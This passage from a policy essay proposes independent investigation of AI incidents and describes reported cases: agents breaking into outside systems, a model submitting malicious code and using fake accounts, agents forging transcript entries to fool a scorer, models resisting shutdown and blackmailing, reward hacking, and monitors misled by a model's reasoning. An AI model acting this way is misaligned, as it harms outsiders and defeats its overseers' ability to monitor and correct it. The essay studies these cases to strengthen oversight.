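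Others stress the danger of the model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports safety experts' view that the break-in showed OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. A weaker model could not have done it, so ability was a necessary cause. But ability does not explain why the agents targeted a company unrelated to their task.

The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an admission second. He may be right, but OpenAI's motive for the announcement cannot explain why the attack happened.

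A finding of several causes can be as self-serving as a finding of one if the company chooses the causes. OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of the three is a decision by a manager, which is convenient for OpenAI. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI does describe the missed warnings and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But "rare" is hard to accept when Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes.

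### Duties to write into the mandate

A legislature could reduce these problems by giving the investigator specific duties:

1. Examine every level at which somebody could have prevented the event, including the model, the test or product, the staff on duty, senior management, suppliers and government.
2. Early in the investigation, write down the main rival explanations, including those of the company and its critics, and what evidence would count against each. Publish the results with the final report.
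3. Say whether each cause is established, likely or unknown, and give the evidence.
4. Distinguish causes from contributing factors.
5. State where the investigation stopped tracing each important cause, and why.
6. Address a recommendation to someone who can act on each established or likely cause, or explain why none is needed.
7. Leave liability to the courts, but never omit a cause because readers might infer blame from it.

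The second duty would have helped the financial crisis commission. Wallison's theory made a testable prediction about which mortgages would fail, and a public commitment to test it in the first months might have narrowed the dispute long before the final drafts. Engineers could also test both explanations in the Hugging Face case. The careless-laboratory explanation predicts that a well-built sandbox would have held the same agents, and the dangerous-model explanation predicts that the agents would have kept looking for ways out even on solvable tasks.

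Words such as "likely" need a fixed meaning, or commissioners will bargain over them. Australia's investigators have used a threshold of about two chances in three. A number would be too precise for a question like the influence of competition, where the answer may remain unknown for a long time. The investigator should be free to report that it is unknown without dropping the question.

The duty to look for higher-level causes needs a limit, because every AI failure can be traced to rivalry between companies, and from there to investors and foreign policy. A workable rule would be to include a condition only if evidence connects it to a decision in the case and an identifiable body could have changed that condition. For example, competition would belong in the report if messages showed that OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July to meet a release date, but citing it without such evidence would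 be speculation.

The mandate has to name government among the parties the investigator can examine, since officials will seldom volunteer for it. In its Tempe investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board criticised Arizona and asked NHTSA to do more. In AI, governments also run tests themselves. GovAI's list of recent incidents includes an agent's attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The British government's AI Security Institute was running that test, and a mandate that covered only companies would have excluded the institute.

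Testing every theory proposed online would take too long, so the law should require the investigator to test only explanations that have some evidence behind them and would lead to different repairs.

### Which failures to investigate

The federal definition of a control incident would make a better trigger than California's threshold, which did not cover the Hugging Face incident. The federal definition covers failures during training, testing and internal use, where much of the trouble in 2026 began. It excludes tests in which the operator tells a model to escape a contained environment and the model does so. The law could add near misses, as Kara recommends.

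The drawback is the number of cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents at major developers, from faked results to sandbox escapes, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. California says OpenAI alone admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If five developers each had that many in a year, an investigator would receive more than one case a day, and METR expects a full investigation of one incident to take weeks or months.

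A narrower rule for full investigations would be manageable. The law could require one whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission. The cases public in 2026 include OpenAI's break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, Anthropic's four, Google's during an outside laboratory's test, and at least one by a Meta model. Those are at least eight cases, but they might need only perhaps five investigations if one team handled Anthropic's four together, since they shared a configuration error. The true number is probably higher, because companies disclosed some of these cases late and only after searching for them. The investigator should also be able to open a case that falls outside the rule, such as Anthropic's visa applications.

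Other control incidents and near misses could go into a database, with a short inquiry into a sample of them. Accident boards already vary their effort this way. The NTSB deals with well over a thousand aviation accidents a year and sends a large team to very few. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to the standard categories of human error that aviation uses to find patterns across many reports. In *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), the Energy Institute likewise advises operators in its industry to set clear priorities for which incidents and near misses to investigate, and to share the lessons widely.

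Near-miss reports should not lead automatically to a full investigation. Anthropic found its fourth incident by searching its own records more thoroughly. Besides the cost, months of inquiry after every such discovery would give companies a reason to search less.

The first serious near miss at OpenAI came on 26 May, when agents reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. An investigator who had learned of it in May might have found the shared software, the unsolvable tasks and the rewards for cheating in time. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise it as a near miss. The team that saw the activity knew the agents were breaking the rules, and OpenAI has not said what the team did with that information.

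## Evidence: what an AI investigator must be able to see

An investigator who had reached OpenAI in May would still have had to explain why its agents tried to get onto the internet, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that anyone can. Engineers train a model on vast amounts of text and then reward it for completing tasks, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. This produces billions of numbers, and nobody can look up a motive in them. The model's own explanation may not help, because it isn't guaranteed to match what caused the behaviour.

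Developers also struggle to explain their own models' failures. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, OpenAI could say only that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined badly. Anthropic had to correct its first explanation of its models' break-ins. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in August 2026 that a model had attacked outsiders during one of its tests, AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

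The sceptic is largely right about motives, but investigators can learn a good deal without them. The NTSB can't know what a dead pilot was thinking, but it can find out whether a warning sounded and whether other crews make the same mistake in a simulator. After an AI failure, investigators can similarly ask what would have made the model behave differently. Engineers can test that directly by running the same model from the same point hundreds of times.

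### Rerunning the model

The AISI incident is the best public example. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

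In its written reasoning, the model called these people "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The obvious explanation was that the model was honestly confused, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long run, software periodically replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue. A separate program with no internet access made up the responses to the model's actions. The researchers also asked the model at the same point whether the attack would harm anyone.

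After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sampled run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If confusion about the maintainer had been the main cause, correcting it should have prevented most attacks, so clearer labels on simulated targets would have been a poor fix.

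The same technique produced a different result for another model. In one of the four incidents that METR is investigating, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and broke into its systems. When Anthropic reran the model from points during the attack, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old lowered the rate only to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the user's instructions lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission, so clearly stating what it may access looks like a good fix for this model.

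Investigators can also use reruns to test a repair before recommending it. In another of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. In reruns, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps after it. This suggests that a rule stated once, at the start of a test lasting many hours, may have very little effect.

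A single transcript can also make a model look safer than it is. In one, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but in reruns from that moment it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

One weakness of the method is that the reruns take place in a simulation, which newer models seem better at noticing. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to mean much. Another weakness is that the results depend on how questions are worded. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked despite saying, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between words and actions. In the AISI incident, the two organisations investigating were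 the one that ran the test and the one that built the model. They shared their findings as they worked, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had no connection to each other. AISI is now sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Investigators want to know why agents kept escaping from a sandbox during a hacking test. They suspect that some tasks were impossible and that the agents misunderstood the scoring and had too much time. They run the model 200 times under the original conditions and 200 times under each of four variations.

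| Condition | Runs with an escape, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 60 | 30% |
| Impossible tasks replaced with solvable ones | 12 | 6% |
| Scoring explained to the agents | 24 | 12% |
| Solvable tasks and scoring explained | 2 | 1% |
| Time limit halved | 56 | 28% |

Replacing the impossible tasks lowers the escape rate by 24 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, but with this many runs the true reduction is probably between about 17 and 31 points, which is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed. Halving the time limit lowers the rate by only two points, and the true effect could be anything from an increase of 7 points to a reduction of 11. This makes time less likely to be a major cause, though it could still be a minor one. It also answers the objection that agents with solvable tasks escaped less often merely because they finished sooner.

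The number of runs matters. If the investigators had made only 20 runs of each kind and seen six escapes in one kind and one in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

The example also shows that people with rival explanations can each have good evidence. Replacing the impossible tasks prevents 48 of the 60 escapes, so a critic could attribute 80% of the problem to the test. Explaining the scoring prevents 36, so someone else could attribute 60% to the misunderstanding about scoring. The shares add up to 140% because many of the escapes depended on both conditions. An investigator should publish the rates for every combination and decline to divide the blame into percentages.

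### Looking for the cause in training

Reruns show what triggers a behaviour, but not how the model developed the tendency. To find that out, investigators can search the training records for similar behaviour and check whether training rewarded it. There are too many records for people to read, so investigators use an AI classifier, a model instructed to flag a particular pattern.

Anthropic searched this way for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a rule, talks itself out of following it and breaks it. The classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had been rewarding this reasoning. In about one episode in 4,000, the model excused bad behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, mostly in tasks where a design flaw blocked the intended solution. This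 behaviour resembles the later incidents, but Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause.

A stronger test is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a frontier model from scratch would be extremely expensive, so investigators would usually have to repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model.

Anthropic has tried something close to the reverse, adding the suspected cause instead of removing it. It built a simplified copy of the situation that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewards for cheating helped cause the real attack. It isn't proof, because the model was Anthropic's rather than OpenAI's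 and Anthropic had made the hacking easy on purpose. Removing the rewards from OpenAI's own training would give much better evidence, but nobody can do that without OpenAI's data and computers.

Some developers can also translate parts of a model's internal activity into sentences. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of those actions, Anthropic's translation tool produced text suggesting that the model was treating the surroundings as real. The text these tools produce is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

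### A bad action and a bad motive

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on "model forensics", warns against inferring intent from a bad action alone. In its main example, a model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was trying to make a program run faster and did not realise what the code was for, a simple filter that asks for approval before any deletion would be enough. But if it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

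The post calls the first case a mistake, because the model caused harm without realising it, and the second misalignment, because the model knew it was acting against its user's intentions. It lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. Some models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves, but stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown came first. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail 86% of the time when it faced deletion. Removing an instruction to think about its situation and goals cut this to 18%.

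The second case is more worrying than the first, since a model that blackmails people 18% of the time without such an instruction is still dangerous. But both show why an investigator should work out what each explanation predicts and then test it. The post does this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that sometimes cheated on a tedious job of correcting errors in code. If it was avoiding effort, it should have cheated less when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it knew it was doing wrong, one might expect it to choose a narrow review that would miss the cheating, but it showed no tendency to do so. The authors conclude that the model was lazy and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they admit that it could have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

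Mythos 5 is a harder case. It often said that an attack would hurt a real person, and in separate runs under the same circumstances, it attacked. This looks more like misalignment than a mistake, but a model that recognises harm when asked about it may not consider it while working on a task, and Mythos 5 frequently attacked without mentioning harm at all. An investigator could recommend a way to close this gap without deciding whether the model "really" knew that it was causing harm.

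### The records each explanation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sorts the possible causes of an incident into three classes. It recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and that they give investigators access to the system itself. The table roughly matches these records to the classes, with examples from the Hugging Face break-in.

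| Class of factor | What it covers | Example | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the software around the model | Rewards for cheating during training | Training documentation and access to the model |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | Impossible tasks and a flaw in shared software | The full instructions, details of the tools and whatever they returned |
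| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The belief that a scorer would read the transcripts | Activity logs, including written reasoning |

The classes are useful because they help identify repairs that different people can make. If an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page and sends out private data, its developer can improve the filtering and its user can block untrusted sites. But a manager's decision to resume a test does not clearly fit any of the classes, so investigators would also need staff messages and records of any alarms.

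METR's July 2026 list, as reported by The Decoder, is more demanding about access. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked, interviews with staff, and permission to run classifiers over the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add retraining with parts of the data removed. METR's own researchers had less access than this at OpenAI.

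### Altered records and unreliable readers

Even a complete set of transcripts may be inaccurate. Of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, at least 96 (about 7%) contained false entries that the agents had created. The agents expected an automated scorer and, to fool it, had developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed an agent's command to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

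The researchers found only small, obvious experiments among the false entries, and saw no sign that agents had rewritten their records on a large scale or were trying to fool human investigators. But the researchers could not rule out better forgeries, which would have been harder to notice. Some records were also missing, partly because agents' computing environments had reset and wiped recent activity.

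The researchers checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any investigator could copy this check. A better safeguard is a separate system that records every action as it happens and that the agents cannot access. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over the computers that held their message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until the next day.

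The amount of text was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was five million, a person would need about six weeks to read one transcript full-time, and more than 150 years to read all 1,300. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

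The AI made serious errors. While preparing a draft chart, it missed a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers caught no deliberate lies, but they were not confident that they would have. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But the review would have been impossible in six days without AI, and Hugging Face's own records support its account of the main events.

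A model's written reasoning can also mislead an AI that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the PyPI transcript, the system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With the written reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%. Investigators should have AI readers judge both the full transcript and the actions alone, and look closely wherever the two judgments differ.

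Investigators could also test the AI readers beforehand by mixing in transcripts whose contents the investigators already know, including some with forged entries, and publish the readers' scores. People should check a random sample as well as the passages the AI recommends. The main reader should come from a different developer than the agent under investigation, since a model may be too lenient towards agents like itself. However, a competitor's model could have biases of its own, and the agent's developer would have to let it see confidential data.

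Comparisons between groups of reruns are more trustworthy than the figure for any one group. If a classifier misses a fifth of the escapes in every group, the measured rates will be too low, but the groups will probably still rank in the right order. The best protection against mistakes is to let other people repeat the work. Anthropic has published the PyPI transcript for this purpose, and anyone who doubts the company's explanation can look for a better one.

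### Powers to obtain the evidence

An AI investigator needs the power to subpoena documents and testimony, but a subpoena for documents does not clearly oblige a company to run a model. The NTSB may examine and test an aircraft's parts. An AI law should likewise let the investigator run the models involved, change their instructions and environment, and require the developer to provide the necessary computing power and technical help.

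Testing is possible only if the evidence survives. Wijk and colleagues found that some transcripts from the July attack seemed to have been cut off early. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that rerunning an incident requires at least the transcript and a copy of the files on the agent's computer. The law should require that these be preserved, along with the exact version of the model, its instructions, the software around it, the monitoring alarms and the records of what training rewarded. Even then, investigators will have to simulate any outside websites, because they may have changed since the incident.

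Records have to last long enough for someone to discover the incident. In August 2026 Anthropic found a break-in that had happened in January, and a company that deleted its logs after three months would never have found it. A year seems a sensible minimum for records of training, testing and internal use, with an automatic extension once anyone reports an incident. Developers should keep ordinary customers' conversations for less time because they contain private information. Old models are attractive to thieves, so developers should encrypt them, as OpenAI did with the main model from July, but an investigator should be able to have them decrypted and run in a secure facility.

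Developers will reasonably worry about trade secrets. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts of the July test while a larger group worked from redacted copies. A public investigator could do the same, with criminal penalties for leaks. It should also make the final decision about what to publish, subject to court appeal. The NTSB may publish a trade secret when health or safety requires it, normally after giving the company a chance to object.

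### The people who know

The investigator must be able to ask OpenAI's staff why they resumed the test on 7 July, because no transcript will show their reasons. It must be able to interview them without their managers present and to protect what they say, as with accident witnesses. It should also hear from employees who come forward on their own, because they may know about records that nobody has thought to request.

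On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an internal investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

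The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, but enforcing them can frighten the employees an investigator most needs to hear from. With a voluntary reviewer such as METR, the company also decides what its staff may say, and an employee who misjudges the limits can lose their job.

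A law could make those limits much clearer by stating that company policies and confidentiality agreements do not apply to information an employee gives the investigator about a possible incident. California's SB 53 already protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or some colleagues, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator. The protection should also cover contractors, and an employer that dismisses someone soon after such a disclosure should have to prove that it had another reason.

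### What the public can safely see

In May 2026 the NTSB withdrew public files after people used AI to recreate cockpit audio from them. US law forbids the board to release cockpit recordings, largely to spare crews and their families, but the board can publish relevant parts of the transcript. The files had seemed safe to release until software could use them to approximate the protected recordings.

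An AI investigator would face this problem constantly. A transcript with the names removed may still contain enough detail for another model to work out which company the agents attacked, or to repeat the attack. Competitors could also use long passages of a model's reasoning to train their own systems. Before releasing a file, the investigator should have capable models try to recover what it removed. It should repeat this test as models improve, though it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

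Withholding everything would be worse, because the NTSB's published evidence is one of the main reasons people with different interests can argue from the same facts. The investigator could publish the timeline, the rates from every set of reruns, and short extracts, and let qualified outside researchers read the full transcripts under supervision. Those researchers should include critics of both the developer and the investigator, because critics have the strongest motive to find mistakes.

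## Independence from government and from AI companies

An investigator with complete evidence may still write a timid report if someone who looks bad in it can dismiss the investigator, cut the budget or withhold the next invitation. People call all of this a lack of independence, but each problem needs its own remedy. Six questions separate them:

1. Who appoints the investigators?
2. Who can dismiss them?
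3. Who pays for the work?
4. Who chooses which failures they examine?
5. Who approves the text of the report?
6. Whom did they work for before, and whom might they work for next?

The table gives the answers for three US bodies. The Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial chemical accidents, and the Cyber Safety Review Board studied major cyberattacks until January 2025.

| Question | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
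|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with Senate approval | President, with Senate approval | Department of Homeland Security |
| Dismissal | Only for cause under the statute, but a court has rejected that limit | Only for cause under the statute, now doubtful | The department, at any time |
| Money | Congress, every year | Congress, every year | The department |
| Choice of cases | Statute and board | Statute and board | White House and department |
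| Final text | Members vote | Members vote | Members agreed it and sent it through the department |
| Other jobs | Full-time members, some from industry | Full-time members | Private-sector members kept their company jobs |

One of the first two boards fared better than the other, and the third was not tame, contrary to what one would expect from the table.

### The NTSB and the president's power to dismiss

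Until 1974, the NTSB was part of the Department of Transportation, which handled its budget and staff. The department also contained the FAA, whose mistakes the board had to expose. In a 1974 act, Congress wrote that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the others. The act required the board to send Congress a copy of every budget request it gave the White House, so that officials could not cut a request without Congress noticing. It also allowed the president to dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

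Funk (2026), in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*, reports that such dismissals were very unusual before 2025. On 5 May 2025, Alvin Brown, a Democrat on the NTSB, received a brief email from the White House ending his appointment immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to *Brown v. Trump*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit he filed a month later. The Senate filled his seat while the case was still open. It confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, by 50–45 on party lines (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026). DeLeeuw joined in March 2026, just after the board had finished its report on the collision involving an American Airlines regional jet.

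The White House dismissed a second member that month, the Republican Todd Inman, and this time it gave reasons. PBS News' *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct* (2026) lists drinking on the job, harassing staff and misusing government resources, all of which Inman denied. If the allegations are true, the board is probably better off without him. But he says he received no explanation when he lost the job, and the public still has only the White House's allegations and his denial.

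The Supreme Court then changed the law for independent agencies generally in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held on 29 June, by six votes to three, that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission writes binding rules, penalises companies and sues them, and the majority counted all of this as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that dozens of agencies had been designed around. A separate decision on the same day preserved the Federal Reserve governors' protection against dismissal.

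The justices did not settle where executive power ends. They acknowledged that some offices may have none, and cited an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An accident board's powers seem to be of the second kind. Brown's lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) had argued that the NTSB does not wield substantial executive power. Judge Dabney Friedrich disagreed and dismissed Brown's case on 31 October 2026. The docket showed no appeal by 16 November.

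Friedrich's ruling is from only one district court, and the NTSB is an imperfect test of the question because it also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. Congress could leave appeals out of an AI board's duties, but it would be harder to leave out the power to compel evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's view that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Ordering a developer to hand over its logs and run its model seems to fit that description closely.

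Congress may therefore have to choose between protecting an AI board's members from dismissal and giving the board power to compel evidence. A board that could only request evidence would have the best chance of securing that protection, but it would need developers' consent to get the evidence, as METR does. The power to compel evidence matters more, because a company that never has to hand over its logs can let them disappear, whereas a dismissed member can still complain in public.

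The research service notes that Congress can still require a quorum, a minimum number of members, for an agency to act, or demand more than a bare majority. The NTSB's quorum is three. In August, the NTSB (2026) announced that its vice chairman, Michael Graham, would retire on 2 October. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, noted that this would leave exactly three members unless a new one joined first, and that Graham had won a new five-year term only in May.

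A quorum rule stops a president from running a board through one loyal member. But it also lets a president easily silence the board by dismissing members and nominating no replacements. An AI law could require a quorum to adopt the final report but let the staff open cases, secure evidence and publish facts without one.

Career investigators also need protection from being fired. Lawfare describes a case in which a judge had to consider whether, after the Slaughter decision, Congress can still restrict the firing of lower-ranking officials. Until higher courts settle this, nobody can promise these investigators that a future president will not be able to fire them directly.

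There is no sign so far that the dismissals have changed the NTSB's findings. Eight months after Brown lost his seat, the board blamed the FAA, an agency of the president's own government, for the Washington collision. But members who have seen two colleagues dismissed may criticize the government less in future reports, and outsiders would have no way of knowing what they had left out.

### The board that criticised Microsoft

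The Cyber Safety Review Board had almost none of the NTSB's protections. President Biden ordered it created in 2021, and it started work the following year with 15 members from government and industry. A Homeland Security official chaired it, with a Google security executive as his deputy. The Biden administration asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

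Although the board was weak, it wrote one of the harshest official reports on an American technology company. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers got the key and corrected it only after months of questions from the board. Microsoft accepted responsibility for the problems the report identified.

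The board members' industry jobs gave them the knowledge to question Microsoft closely, but also created a conflict of interest, since Google competes with Microsoft for email and cloud customers. The deputy chair, a Google executive, sensibly stepped aside from the review, and the co-founder of a policy institute took her place. Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena, perhaps partly because the US government is one of its largest customers.

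The choice of cases was a bigger weakness, because readers have no report to judge when officials quietly drop a case. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered several federal agencies. The White House and the department instead had the board study a flaw in widely used free software, and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

In January 2025 the new administration ended the membership of every advisory committee in the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. Because the decision covered every committee, it was unlikely to be revenge for the board's report on Microsoft. But it interrupted the board's investigation of how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks. If a board exists only by a president's order, the next president can end it, even if nobody objects to its work.

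### The Chemical Safety Board's empty seats

Congress modelled the Chemical Safety Board on the NTSB in 1990, but the board's first serious problems came from its own leaders. Rafael Moure-Eraso, who became chairman in 2010, fell out with colleagues and staff. In January 2015 he and an ally outvoted the third member to cancel rules that had limited the chairman's power. He resigned two months later under pressure from Congress and the White House. A later chair, Katherine Lemos, was the only member for more than a year and resigned in 2022 after disagreements with two new colleagues. Legal protection may have prolonged the first dispute, because it made Moure-Eraso harder to remove even though both political parties wanted him gone.

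Since then, the main threat has come from outside. *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (Safety+Health) reports that the White House sought to eliminate the board in five consecutive budget requests under President Trump. Congress refused each time. *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (American Society of Safety Professionals, 2026) puts the board's fiscal 2026 funding at $14 million, up from the $8.2 million the House first allocated. *Trump wants to close federal watchdog probing W.Va.’s chemical disasters* (Spencer, 2026) reports another proposal to cut the board's funding, made while it was investigating a leak that had killed two workers in West Virginia.

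Chemical companies have been among the defenders of the US Chemical Safety Board. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*, and The Spokesman-Review quotes a chlorine producers' group calling for full funding. Companies may like the board because it cannot fine them, but they also have a good reason to want its reports, which show them how to prevent explosions at their own plants.

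Keeping the board's seats filled has been harder than keeping its funding. By May 2026 only two of the five members remained, and Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* reports that both their terms end in February. Safety+Health also describes the board as lacking a quorum, though the board's regulations let it act with however many members are in office. If nobody replaces the last two, it will have no members left to act.

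*Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy* (Tabuchi, 2026) reports that in May the pair publicly opposed the administration's plan to weaken accident-prevention rules, calling it "a significant step backwards". They may have had less to lose because they were near the end of their terms, but speaking out still took some courage.

### Why legal protection was not enough

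The law gave the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board nearly the same independence, but the NTSB has many more staff, is far better known and has more allies. Those allies include the families of crash victims, who can put political pressure on a member of Congress who tries to close it. Legal protections can block some kinds of interference, but they cannot ensure that the chairman is competent, that empty seats are filled or that the president wants the findings.

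Britain has managed with less formal separation. Its Air Accidents Investigation Branch sits inside the Department for Transport, but regulations leave the conduct of investigations to its inspectors, and ministers have generally respected this. If they stopped, the branch would struggle to stay independent. Any AI investigator will also depend on ministers' restraint, but it will start without an established custom of it. It could earn allies fairly quickly by publishing findings that help other developers fix their own sandboxes, and by keeping organisations affected by its cases well informed.

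### When the government tester investigates itself

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was testing a model made by Anthropic when the model took harmful actions against people outside the test. The institute's own researchers then investigated, and Anthropic published a separate assessment. The institute is part of a government department, and it had designed the test, chosen to investigate the incident and approved the text of its own report. On most of the six questions, the institute was about as independent of the event as OpenAI was of the Hugging Face break-in.

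The arrangement was still better than a single self-investigation because the institute would look better if the model were at fault, while Anthropic would look better if the test were. The institute found that confusion about the setting did not explain the attacks, which suited it because confusion would have pointed to its own test design. Anthropic could have contested this finding but instead called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is decent evidence because the admission went against its own interest.

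But the institute and Anthropic also need each other. The institute cannot do its job without access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic benefits when it can tell customers that a government has tested them. Both concentrated on the model's behaviour, which a testing institute is more comfortable examining and a laboratory finds interesting. An outsider would have spent as long on the staff, asking who decided to leave the internet connection on, who was watching, and what would have made them stop the run. METR's review of the transcripts should help explain what the model did, but transcripts will not answer most of those questions, and METR also needs Anthropic's goodwill.

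In both Britain and the United States, an investigator that belonged to the agency running the government's own model tests would have to step aside whenever one of those tests went wrong. Britain could give such cases to an AI investigation branch in a different department.

### Auditors whom the companies hire

The six companies that promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 will each choose their own. Reuters reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may pick their auditors before there are standards to audit against.

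Economists have tested what happens when the inspected party picks the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

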